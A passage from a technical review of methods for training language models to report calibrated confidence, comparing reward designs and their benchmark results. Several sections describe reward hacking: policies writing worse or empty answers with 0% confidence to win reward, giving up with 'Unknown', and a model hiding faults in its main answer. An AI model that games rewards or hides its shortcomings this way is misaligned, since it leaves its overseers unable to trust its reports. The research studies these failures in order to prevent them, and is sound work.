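The choice of w also determines whether a policy that states zero confidence has an incentive to improve its answers. At w = 2 and s = 0, the formula returns exactly the average, so a good answer and a terrible one both earn 0.7 and the policy has no such incentive. At w = 3, with zero confidence, the answer scored 0.2 would earn 0.95 and the answer scored 1.2 only 0.45. A policy could then gain by writing a worse answer and stating zero confidence in it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward allows it.

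Comparing r0 to a single average causes another problem. Because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, a reward model could score every answer about cooking two points above every answer about history without increasing its loss. PPO-C would then reward high confidence about cooking and low confidence about history, even if the policy answered history questions more accurately.

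The running average is essential. When Leng and colleagues held it at its starting value, the Llama policy was about as overconfident as one trained to state its confidence with an ordinary reward model. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.225, against 0.046 with the running average, and AUROC fell to 0.51. This is probably because scores rise during PPO. If the average doesn't rise with them, almost every answer counts as above average, and the policy is rewarded for high confidence almost every time.

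### Preferred answers and correct answers

Both methods treat an answer as good if people preferred it or if a reward model predicts that they would. Leng and colleagues show a rejected answer that briefly explains how to detail a car by washing it, polishing and waxing the outside, and vacuuming the inside. The answer contains no obvious error, yet their procedure treats it as better with a stated confidence of 2 than with a high score. Their instruction to the policy also doesn't separate accuracy from helpfulness, because it asks for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response.

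The two meanings differ most on questions where the reward model hasn't learned the facts. If it scores 1632 and 1802 alike, PPO-C gives the policy the same incentive for both years. PPO-M can at least learn to stay neutral, since its ideal gap is zero when q is 50%, but a zero gap doesn't teach the policy to state 60%. The policy can instead learn which kinds of question and answer tend to score well, and this will track correctness only as far as preferences do.

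### Results for PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. They again asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, and compared each method with ordinary PPO on the same six datasets. The table shows the average results.

| Policy and answer style | ECE: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
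| Llama, direct | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama, step by step | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mistral, direct | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mistral, step by step | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

ECE was lower than with ordinary PPO in 47 of 48 comparisons, counting each dataset separately. Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of ordinary PPO in every row, so neither method lowered ECE by making answers much less accurate.

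AUROC fell in 19 of the 48 comparisons, which doesn't fit the statement by Leng and colleagues that both methods "consistently" achieve higher AUROC. Only Mistral with step-by-step reasoning shows a clear gain, with AUROC rising in 11 of 12 comparisons.

SciQ shows how ECE can improve without any gain in ranking. These are the results for direct answers.

| Policy | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
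|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | PPO | 0.911 | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| Llama | PPO-M | 0.898 | 0.027 | 0.612 |
| Llama | PPO-C | 0.906 | 0.032 | 0.589 |
| Mistral | PPO | 0.890 | 0.097 | 0.550 |
| Mistral | PPO-M | 0.888 | 0.011 | 0.509 |
| Mistral | PPO-C | 0.887 | 0.040 | 0.579 |

Accuracy plus ECE is an upper bound on average confidence. For Llama, it fell from 0.98 with PPO to 0.92 with PPO-M and 0.94 with PPO-C. The policies lowered their confidence towards their accuracy of about 90%, but they didn't get better at giving lower confidence to the answers that were wrong. SciQ has only about 100 wrong answers per run, so chance alone can move AUROC by around 0.03. The falls in Llama's AUROC are therefore weak evidence that it got worse at ranking answers by confidence.

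Mistral with PPO-M is the most extreme case. Its ECE of 0.011 is nearly perfect, but its AUROC of 0.509 means that its confidence scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A policy can get this result by writing "9" after almost every answer on a test where it is right 89% of the time. Something similar seems to have happened more widely. Leng and colleagues compared the probabilities of different confidence scores on TruthfulQA and found that ordinary PPO favoured 10 and PPO-M favoured 9. Saying 9 instead of 10 lowers ECE wherever accuracy is 90% or less.

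PPO-C also helps very little when accuracy is far below 90%. On GSM8K with direct answers, Llama was right about 10% of the time after PPO-C but still stated an average confidence of up to 91%. Training had lowered its confidence only slightly from near-certainty, though the formula would reward zero confidence if the reward model scored those answers as poor.

General ability held up fairly well. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions and Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. Higher scores are better on both.

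| Method | Llama: MT-Bench | Llama: Arena-Hard | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

The differences between the three PPO methods are small, and no method is consistently better. Giving confidence more emphasis in training may reduce response quality. With PPO-C on Llama, raising w from 0.5 to 2 reduced ECE on all six datasets, but MT-Bench fell from 8.03 to 7.87 and Arena-Hard from 14.7 to 13.7. With PPO-M, asking for confidence in all single-turn prompts instead of a quarter of them lowered MT-Bench from 8.05 to 7.74 and did not consistently improve ECE.

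Using both methods together did not help either. On SciQ with direct answers, the combination had an ECE of 0.104, worse than ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues suggest that the retrained reward model needs a confidence score at the end of each answer, which PPO-C removes.

### Calibrated DPO

The same four items can train the policy without a separate reward model. Calibrated DPO (CDPO) keeps the usual DPO loss, which compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. It then adds the two confidence comparisons from PPO-M, with an adjustable weight.

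The change alters what the policy learns from. A DPO score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and the two copies of an answer differ only in the confidence score at the end. When the loss subtracts one copy's DPO score from the other's, the probability of the answer cancels out, leaving only the probability of writing a high or low confidence score after that answer. The added terms therefore train the policy to read an answer and predict whether people would prefer it. In PPO, by contrast, a single reward covers the answer and its confidence together, so separating their effects on the reward takes trial and error.

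Leng and colleagues started from models already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same models further with DPO on the same pairs without confidence scores. The results are averages over the six datasets.

| Policy and answer style | ECE: DPO | Control | CDPO | AUROC: DPO | Control | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama, step by step | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
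| Mistral, direct | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, step by step | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

CDPO raised AUROC above the original DPO model's in all 24 comparisons. This is the study's best evidence that preference data can train a model to state lower confidence in the answers it is more likely to get wrong. When Mistral answered SciQ questions directly, its ECE got slightly worse, from 0.085 to 0.097, but its AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.72, the reverse of the pattern seen with PPO-M. The CDPO model would be more useful to a reader deciding which answers to look up.

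More than half of Mistral's improvement in ECE came from the control's additional preference pairs, which contained no confidence scores. The control had almost no effect on Llama, so nearly all of Llama's improvement came from the confidence comparisons.

Mistral's AUROC on direct answers rose by 0.06 with CDPO and fell by 0.02 with PPO-M. Both experiments began from the same fine-tuned model, but they used different preference data before the confidence training and were not tuned to be comparable, so the results don't establish that CDPO is the better method. With CDPO, Llama's accuracy using step-by-step reasoning fell from 65% to 57% on Object Counting and from 58% to 53% on GSM8K. Its Arena-Hard score also fell, from 15.9 to 14.7, while Mistral's rose from 13.4 to 15.9.

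### CONQORD: matching the order of confidence and quality

Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) had tried a method very similar to PPO-M a few months earlier, in *When to Trust LLMs*. They took Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, attached confidences such as 0.9 and 0.1 to each answer, and trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Llama 2 7B then became better calibrated on TruthfulQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but its answers became less accurate.

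Tao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortcut. Their reward model learned to reward bad answers with low confidence as well as good answers with high confidence. Bad answers are easier to write, so a policy can earn the reward by lowering both its quality and its confidence. PPO-M uses nearly the same comparisons but starts from a reward model that already scores good answers higher, which probably explains why it did not lose accuracy.

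Their solution, CONQORD, separates the two jobs. An ordinary reward model scores the quality Q of each answer, without judging its confidence, and a formula then compares the answer with the others in the batch:

reward of answer i = Q of i + α × sum over other answers j of (confidence of i − confidence of j) × (Q of i − Q of j)

Each product is positive if the better answer has the higher confidence. Suppose one answer has quality 1.2 and confidence 0.9, and another has quality 0.2 and confidence 0.4. The product is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. The main experiments use α = 0.4, so both answers gain 0.2 points. With the confidences swapped, both would lose 0.2 points.

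The formula requires only that better answers get higher confidence, but it has the same weakness as PPO-C. With the other answers fixed, the reward is linear in an answer's own confidence, rising if the answer's quality is above the batch average and falling if it is below. The best confidence is therefore again 0 or 1. In one published example, the untrained model was asked how long to wait before reporting a missing person and wrongly replied 24 hours with confidence 0.9. The CONQORD model gave the same answer with confidence 0.0.

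The formula doesn't fully remove the shortcut either. Raising an answer's quality by one point adds 1 to its reward directly, and α × (number of answers) × (own confidence − average confidence) through the comparisons. If the sum covers a batch of 32 answers, the batch size that Tao and colleagues used, and α is 0.4, the second part is 0.4 × 32 × −0.1 = −1.28 for an answer with confidence 0.1 below average. The extra point of quality then lowers that answer's total reward by 0.28.

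CONQORD mostly preserved the models' accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested four models on the 817 TruthfulQA questions and 500 from Natural Questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The table compares each original model with its CONQORD version.

| Model | Test | ECE | Correlation of confidence with quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 24% → 24% |
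| Llama 2 13B | TruthfulQA | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 30% → 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.40 | 42% → 37% |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.34 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.15 | 32% → 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | Natural Questions | 0.39 → 0.29 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 50% → 50% |
| Zephyr 7B | Natural Questions | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.29 | 46% → 45% |
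| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 0.23 → 0.03 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 35% → 35% |

Tao and colleagues do not report AUROC, but the correlation between confidence and quality also measures whether better answers carry higher confidence. It rose in all eight rows, a more consistent result than PPO-M or PPO-C achieved on AUROC, but it remained weak. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but the correlation with quality was only 0.15. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore again came from lowering confidence overall.

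The original models had not been through this RLHF, so the table mixes the effect of the confidence term with the effect of ordinary training for quality. Varying α separates the two effects. As Tao and colleagues raised α from 0 (ordinary RLHF) to 1, ECE fell and accuracy barely changed.

Prompting can achieve some of these gains without training. Tao and colleagues also tried a method that prompts the model to reason step by step and then aggregates its confidence. For Llama 2 13B on TruthfulQA, this method reached 51% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37, better than CONQORD on both. CONQORD had the lower ECE in most other comparisons.

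Even weakly informative confidence can be useful to a system that acts on it. Tao and colleagues let the CONQORD model look up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold, 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on Natural Questions. Looking up documents made low-confidence answers more accurate, but it sometimes made high-confidence answers worse by introducing misleading material.

### Other sources for the honesty reward

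All of these methods use human preferences to define a good answer, whereas SaySelf, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses correctness. As Tan and colleagues describe it, SaySelf first fine-tunes the model on how often its answers are right, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. On the Tartu question, the average Brier penalty would be 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the honest number gets the lower penalty, as it does under any proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues note that accuracy is secondary to calibration in SaySelf. Unlike PPO-M, PPO-C and CONQORD, SaySelf also needs questions with known answers.

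A 2023 Cambridge dissertation describes reward models built from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, for instance to separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. A reward built this way favours answers that agree with the model's own knowledge, even if labelers would have preferred a different answer. This is close to honesty in the sense of asserting what one believes. However, a probe can't correct a false belief, and the policy may find answers that raise the probe's output without being true. The reward also covers only the answer, so a developer who wants an honest "60%" from the policy would still have to score the stated confidence against the probe's output.

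In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI rewards honesty in an output separate from the answer. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, a report on whether the answer followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Admitting a fault therefore doesn't reduce the answer's reward, and the model can't gain by writing a worse answer to match a modest report. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking. The model often admitted to faults it had hidden in its main answer, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The answer can remain as overconfident as before, so a user benefits only if a person or another program reads the confession.

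## Rewarding stated confidence that matches accuracy

Preference data shows only indirectly whether an answer is true, so much of the work since 2025 uses rewards computed by checking the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores stated confidence, so a given answer earns the same reward whether the policy states its doubts honestly or exaggerates its certainty.

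### Does a right-or-wrong reward make models overconfident?

Since this reward doesn't push stated confidence up or down, any change in confidence must be a side effect of training the answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured that side effect in four training runs in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained three open models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and separately trained one of the three on Big-Math, a set of math problems. The last column, accuracy plus ECE capped at 1, is again an upper limit on average confidence.

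| Model and training task | Test | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| | Six new tasks | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | Mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| | Five new tasks | 48% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
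| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16% → 62% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| | Six new tasks | 48% → 51% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61% → 63% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| | Six new tasks | 63% → 66% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

ECE rose in only four of the eight rows, and by no more than 0.02 in two of those, although Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. The limit on confidence rose in all eight rows. They also plotted the confidence scores for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, and nearly all lay between 90% and 100%. The models were close to certain before training and slightly closer afterwards. The large drops in ECE came from better answers, much as they did for Llama3-8B under PPO.

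Even the small rise in confidence may be partly due to how the experimenters asked for it. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave a confidence score as part of its reply. The trained policy had not been trained to do this, so Damani and colleagues added the start of a confidence statement to its finished answer and had it fill in the number. When they had the same policy analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on new tasks was 0.39, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.40.

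Tan and colleagues asked models for a confidence score throughout training. Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward were more overconfident than models trained with rewards that scored the confidence. Because the study compared trained models only with each other, it shows that the right-or-wrong reward fails to correct overconfidence, but not whether it adds any.

### Adding a Brier penalty

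The method that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. With q for the stated confidence, and correctness equal to 1 or 0, the formula is

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

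p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so the average reward is highest when the policy states p. At p = 0.6, the policy averages 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%. PPO-C's reward has no such squared term. It is linear in the stated confidence, so it always peaks at 0 or 1.

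A policy that reports its confidence honestly gets an average reward of p², which rises with p, so it still gains by being accurate. If it gives 1632 a 60% chance of being right and 1802 a 30% chance, answering with honest confidence earns an average of 0.36 for 1632 and 0.09 for 1802. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. The incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a right-or-wrong reward, either improvement would add 0.10.

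The formula needs the reward for correctness because the Brier penalty alone can favor a wrong answer over one that is probably right. Under that penalty, a policy that honestly reports its probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the penalty alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy.

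### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It charges −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Added to a reward of 1 for correctness, it gives an honest policy an average of

p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

An honest 10% answer then averages 0.10 − 0.23 − 0.09, or about −0.23 with unrounded terms. The policy does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The same is true for the Tartu question, where an honest 60% answer averages −0.07. An honest attempt averages more than 0 only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

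Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At every stated confidence q, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty on a right answer minus the penalty on a wrong one. For the Brier score, that difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q) ÷ q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough. Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the reward at 1 also breaks the condition. A policy that honestly reports its probability p of being right then earns an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%.

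To test whether a policy would exploit the gap, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The policy saw up to five earlier draws and could either predict the next one or answer "−1" with 0% confidence. It answered "−1" almost every time with the logarithmic penalty, but kept guessing with the Brier penalty, where it was right 34% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

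On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for RLCR. But the test questions included all the relevant paragraphs, while two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. A policy that gave up only when facts were missing could therefore still have scored well.

Tan and colleagues did find this selective giving up. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with various rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. Their modified HotpotQA removes two paragraphs at random, so some questions lack facts needed to answer them. DeepMath-103K is a set of harder mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy.

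| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| The same, with penalty × 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

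On modified HotpotQA, the full logarithmic penalty cut accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions and by nine-tenths on hard ones. The doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy less, as the theory predicts, because under it giving up has a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of being correct is below 50%. Policies that had given up wrote replies such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

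The theory doesn't predict every result in the table. On hard Big-Math problems, the policy was right about a third of the time, so giving up would have earned more reward on many of them, yet accuracy barely changed under the doubled penalty. On DeepMath, the same penalty reduced accuracy to zero at every difficulty. Training can reinforce giving up only after the policy has tried it by chance, which is presumably more likely on problems that the policy mostly gets wrong at first.

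Shrinking the logarithmic penalty solves the problem in practice. The factor of 0.19 in the last row, which is 1 ÷ ln(202), satisfies the condition at every confidence level above about 0.5%.

Models trained with RLCR were less accurate than those trained with the right-or-wrong reward on nine of the ten difficulty splits that Tan and colleagues report, by about two percentage points at most. A small loss would fit RLCR's weaker incentive to answer hard questions correctly. But the ten splits come from only four training runs per reward, so chance could explain the pattern.

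### Choosing which way to err

RLCR penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points exactly as much as understating it by 20 points. Tan and colleagues show that a developer can make these penalties unequal without rewarding wrong answers. One of their rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On the Tartu question, the policy then receives an average of 0.23 for stating 60%, 0.20 for stating 40% and 0.16 for stating 80%, so overstating lowers the average reward about twice as much as understating.

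Eight rewards can be ordered by how heavily they penalise overconfidence, from the right-or-wrong reward, which does not penalise it at all, to this one. Across three small models, the trained policies mostly fell in the same order. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies were in the wrong format.

Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar under all eight rewards, but the most cautious reward is an exception. On DeepMath, accuracy under this reward was 33% on easy problems and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53% and 42% under the right-or-wrong reward. They prove that the cautious reward gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, so a weak incentive to improve is a more likely cause. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds about 0.016 to the expected reward, half as much as under RLCR.

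### How GRPO can distort the penalty

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the training algorithm maximizes the average reward. GRPO in its usual form doesn't do this, because after subtracting the group's average score, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this division can train a model to be overconfident even when the reward is designed for calibration.

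Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the policy samples two forecasts, 80% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the 90% forecast does better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.69 if it doesn't. On average it loses by 0.13, so training should favour 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores removes the difference in size between the gain and the loss. In a group of two, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% forecast now averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the policy towards more extreme forecasts.

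Bereket and Leskovec tested this by training Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. With standard GRPO, the ECE was 0.29. Without the division it was 0.04, and two other algorithms, including PPO, did equally well. Accuracy was almost the same in every case. All their experiments used a logarithmic reward, so they don't show what happens with right-or-wrong rewards. Their calculations suggest that a Brier reward would be distorted in the same way, but they didn't train a model with one.

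In RLCR the policy judges its own answers, and a group may contain both right and wrong ones, so the arithmetic differs unless every answer in the group is the same. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left out the division.

### RLCR on familiar and new tasks

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The policy reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then gave a confidence between 0 and 1. They compared this policy with one trained on the right-or-wrong reward, both alone and paired with a second 7B model fine-tuned to predict whether the policy's answers were right. They also trained another version, starting from the right-or-wrong policy and applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence.

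| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six new tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward on confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC of these four on both sets of tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. But its ECE of 0.03 makes its confidence look better than it is. A policy that wrote "62%" after every HotpotQA answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's policy used the whole range of confidence scores, and answers with higher scores were more often right, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The version rewarded only for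 the Brier score of its confidence had a Brier score of 0.24, no better than stating the same confidence every time.

An ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still large, though it is less than half that of the right-or-wrong policy. It is also an average, and the results varied widely between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the right-or-wrong policy appeared well calibrated only because its stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on every question.

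The second model did better in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR caught up when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This fine-tuning reduced accuracy on new tasks from 51% to 44%. The policy often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 50%.

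RLCR worked less well for the other two models on HotpotQA. OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B both reached an AUROC of only 0.58 there, and Qwen3-8B's ECE was still 0.23. On new tasks, their AUROCs were higher, at 0.65 and 0.71 respectively.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, and a small part came from the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR policy had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on new tasks, and its replies were about half as long. Adding an analysis to the right-or-wrong policy only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

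Damani and colleagues also checked whether the policy's confidence in competing answers was consistent. If it answers "1632" with 60% confidence in one sample and "1802" with 70% in another, the two are inconsistent, because they total 130% and at most one year can be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR policy's totals clustered around 100%. On new tasks they were often higher, though closer to 100% than those of the right-or-wrong policy. Weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence still gave more right answers than a simple majority vote.

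### Rewarding Doubt: training the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score with no reward for correctness. On its own, this should teach a policy to write bad answers and report low confidence in them. To prevent this, the policy answers first, and the training program then treats the answer as a fixed part of the prompt. The policy next states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number earns a reward. The policy can't learn to raise its reward by writing worse answers, because training doesn't adjust the answer.

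With the answer fixed, the average reward is p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = p. The logarithm penalizes certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. On the Tartu question, stating 60% gives an average reward of −0.67, and stating 90% gives −0.98. Stating 100%, which the program treats as 99.9% to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, gives −2.76. The average Brier penalties for the same three statements are 0.24, 0.33 and 0.40. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescale the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 before training, which doesn't change the best confidence to state.

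They trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on trivia questions (TriviaQA), then tested it without further training on medical exam questions (MedQA) and on CommonsenseQA. For comparison, they trained a probe on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right.

| Test | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Probe: ECE | Probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
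| MedQA | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, and the policy's confidence scores usually ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.86). Ranking also improved on both new tasks, but on CommonsenseQA the confidence scores were as far from the true accuracy as before. The probe transferred even less well than the policy.

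Similar training brought four other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 on TriviaQA. Their ECE varied more, from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the probe had a lower ECE for all four. Training Llama-3-8B on single-answer trivia also reduced its ECE from 0.53 to 0.18 on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers that each need their own score.

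In the same TriviaQA test, PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 and AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, close to those of the untrained model. Neither method uses correct answers in training, so the comparison mainly shows how much using them helps. Measuring the agreement among ten sampled answers from the untrained model gave a higher AUROC of 0.82, but this requires generating ten answers to every question.

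Bani-Harouni and colleagues succeeded by rewarding confidence separately, but when Damani and colleagues also did this, one of their models ended with an AUROC of 0.53 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues suspect the problem was the model they started from. It had already been through right-or-wrong training and gave nearly the same high confidence score every time, so there were few lower scores for the training to reinforce. The tasks also differed, and recalling a trivia answer may leave a clearer internal signal of doubt than combining facts from several paragraphs.

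### From numbers to prose

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt need answers that a program can mark right or wrong, each with a number attached. A paragraph may make a dozen claims and express doubt in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure". Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, found a way to apply a scoring rule to such text, by scoring the forecasts of someone who has read it. By their definition, a model is calibrated if people who rely on its paragraphs can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Training works as follows:

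1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and have a language model turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Have the policy write the paragraph.
3. Give the paragraph and the original question to a simulated reader, which lists the possible answers it finds in the text and assigns each a probability.
4. Reward the policy with the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the true answer.

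Suppose the policy writes, with about 60% confidence, that the University of Tartu opened in 1632, but says it may have opened in 1802. A reader who takes this at face value gives 1632, the correct year, a probability of 60%, so the reward is ln(0.6), or −0.51. A paragraph that flatly states 1632 would get a reward close to 0, the maximum. If it flatly states 1802, or never mentions a year, the reader gives 1632 almost no probability and the reward is very low.

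This design can use the logarithmic score without the problem that arises when that score is added to a reward for correctness. In RLCR, the policy forecasts whether its own answer is right, so it can guarantee an accurate forecast by giving a wrong answer and predicting that it is wrong. Here the forecast is about when the university opened, which the policy's paragraph cannot change. If the policy gives up, the reader is left with no probability on the true year, which the score penalizes.

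The reward again depends on learned models, because the simulated reader consists of two language models fine-tuned to imitate the forecasts of a larger one. The reader's task is much easier than an ordinary reward model's, since the dataset supplies the year the university opened and the reader only has to infer what the paragraph implies. It can still misread a phrase, and a policy could learn to exploit such errors. Band and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit this, then tested the finished policy with human readers.

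The researchers started from Llama 2 7B, which rarely expressed doubt without further training. For each request, they sampled many paragraphs from it and had a larger model merge them into one summary, whose stated confidence in each claim reflected how often the claim appeared. They fine-tuned the 7B model on these summaries to get the starting policy for reinforcement learning. They mainly compared the final policy with one trained on the same questions but rewarded by a model that predicted whether a paragraph contained the right answer.

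On TriviaQA, readers of the calibrated policy's paragraphs made forecasts with a clearly lower ECE, and their top answers were at least as accurate. This held for simulated readers and for people, whom Band and colleagues told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. Their forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the policy had not expressed the same doubt about everything. Reinforcement learning improved both ECE and accuracy over fine-tuning on the summaries alone.

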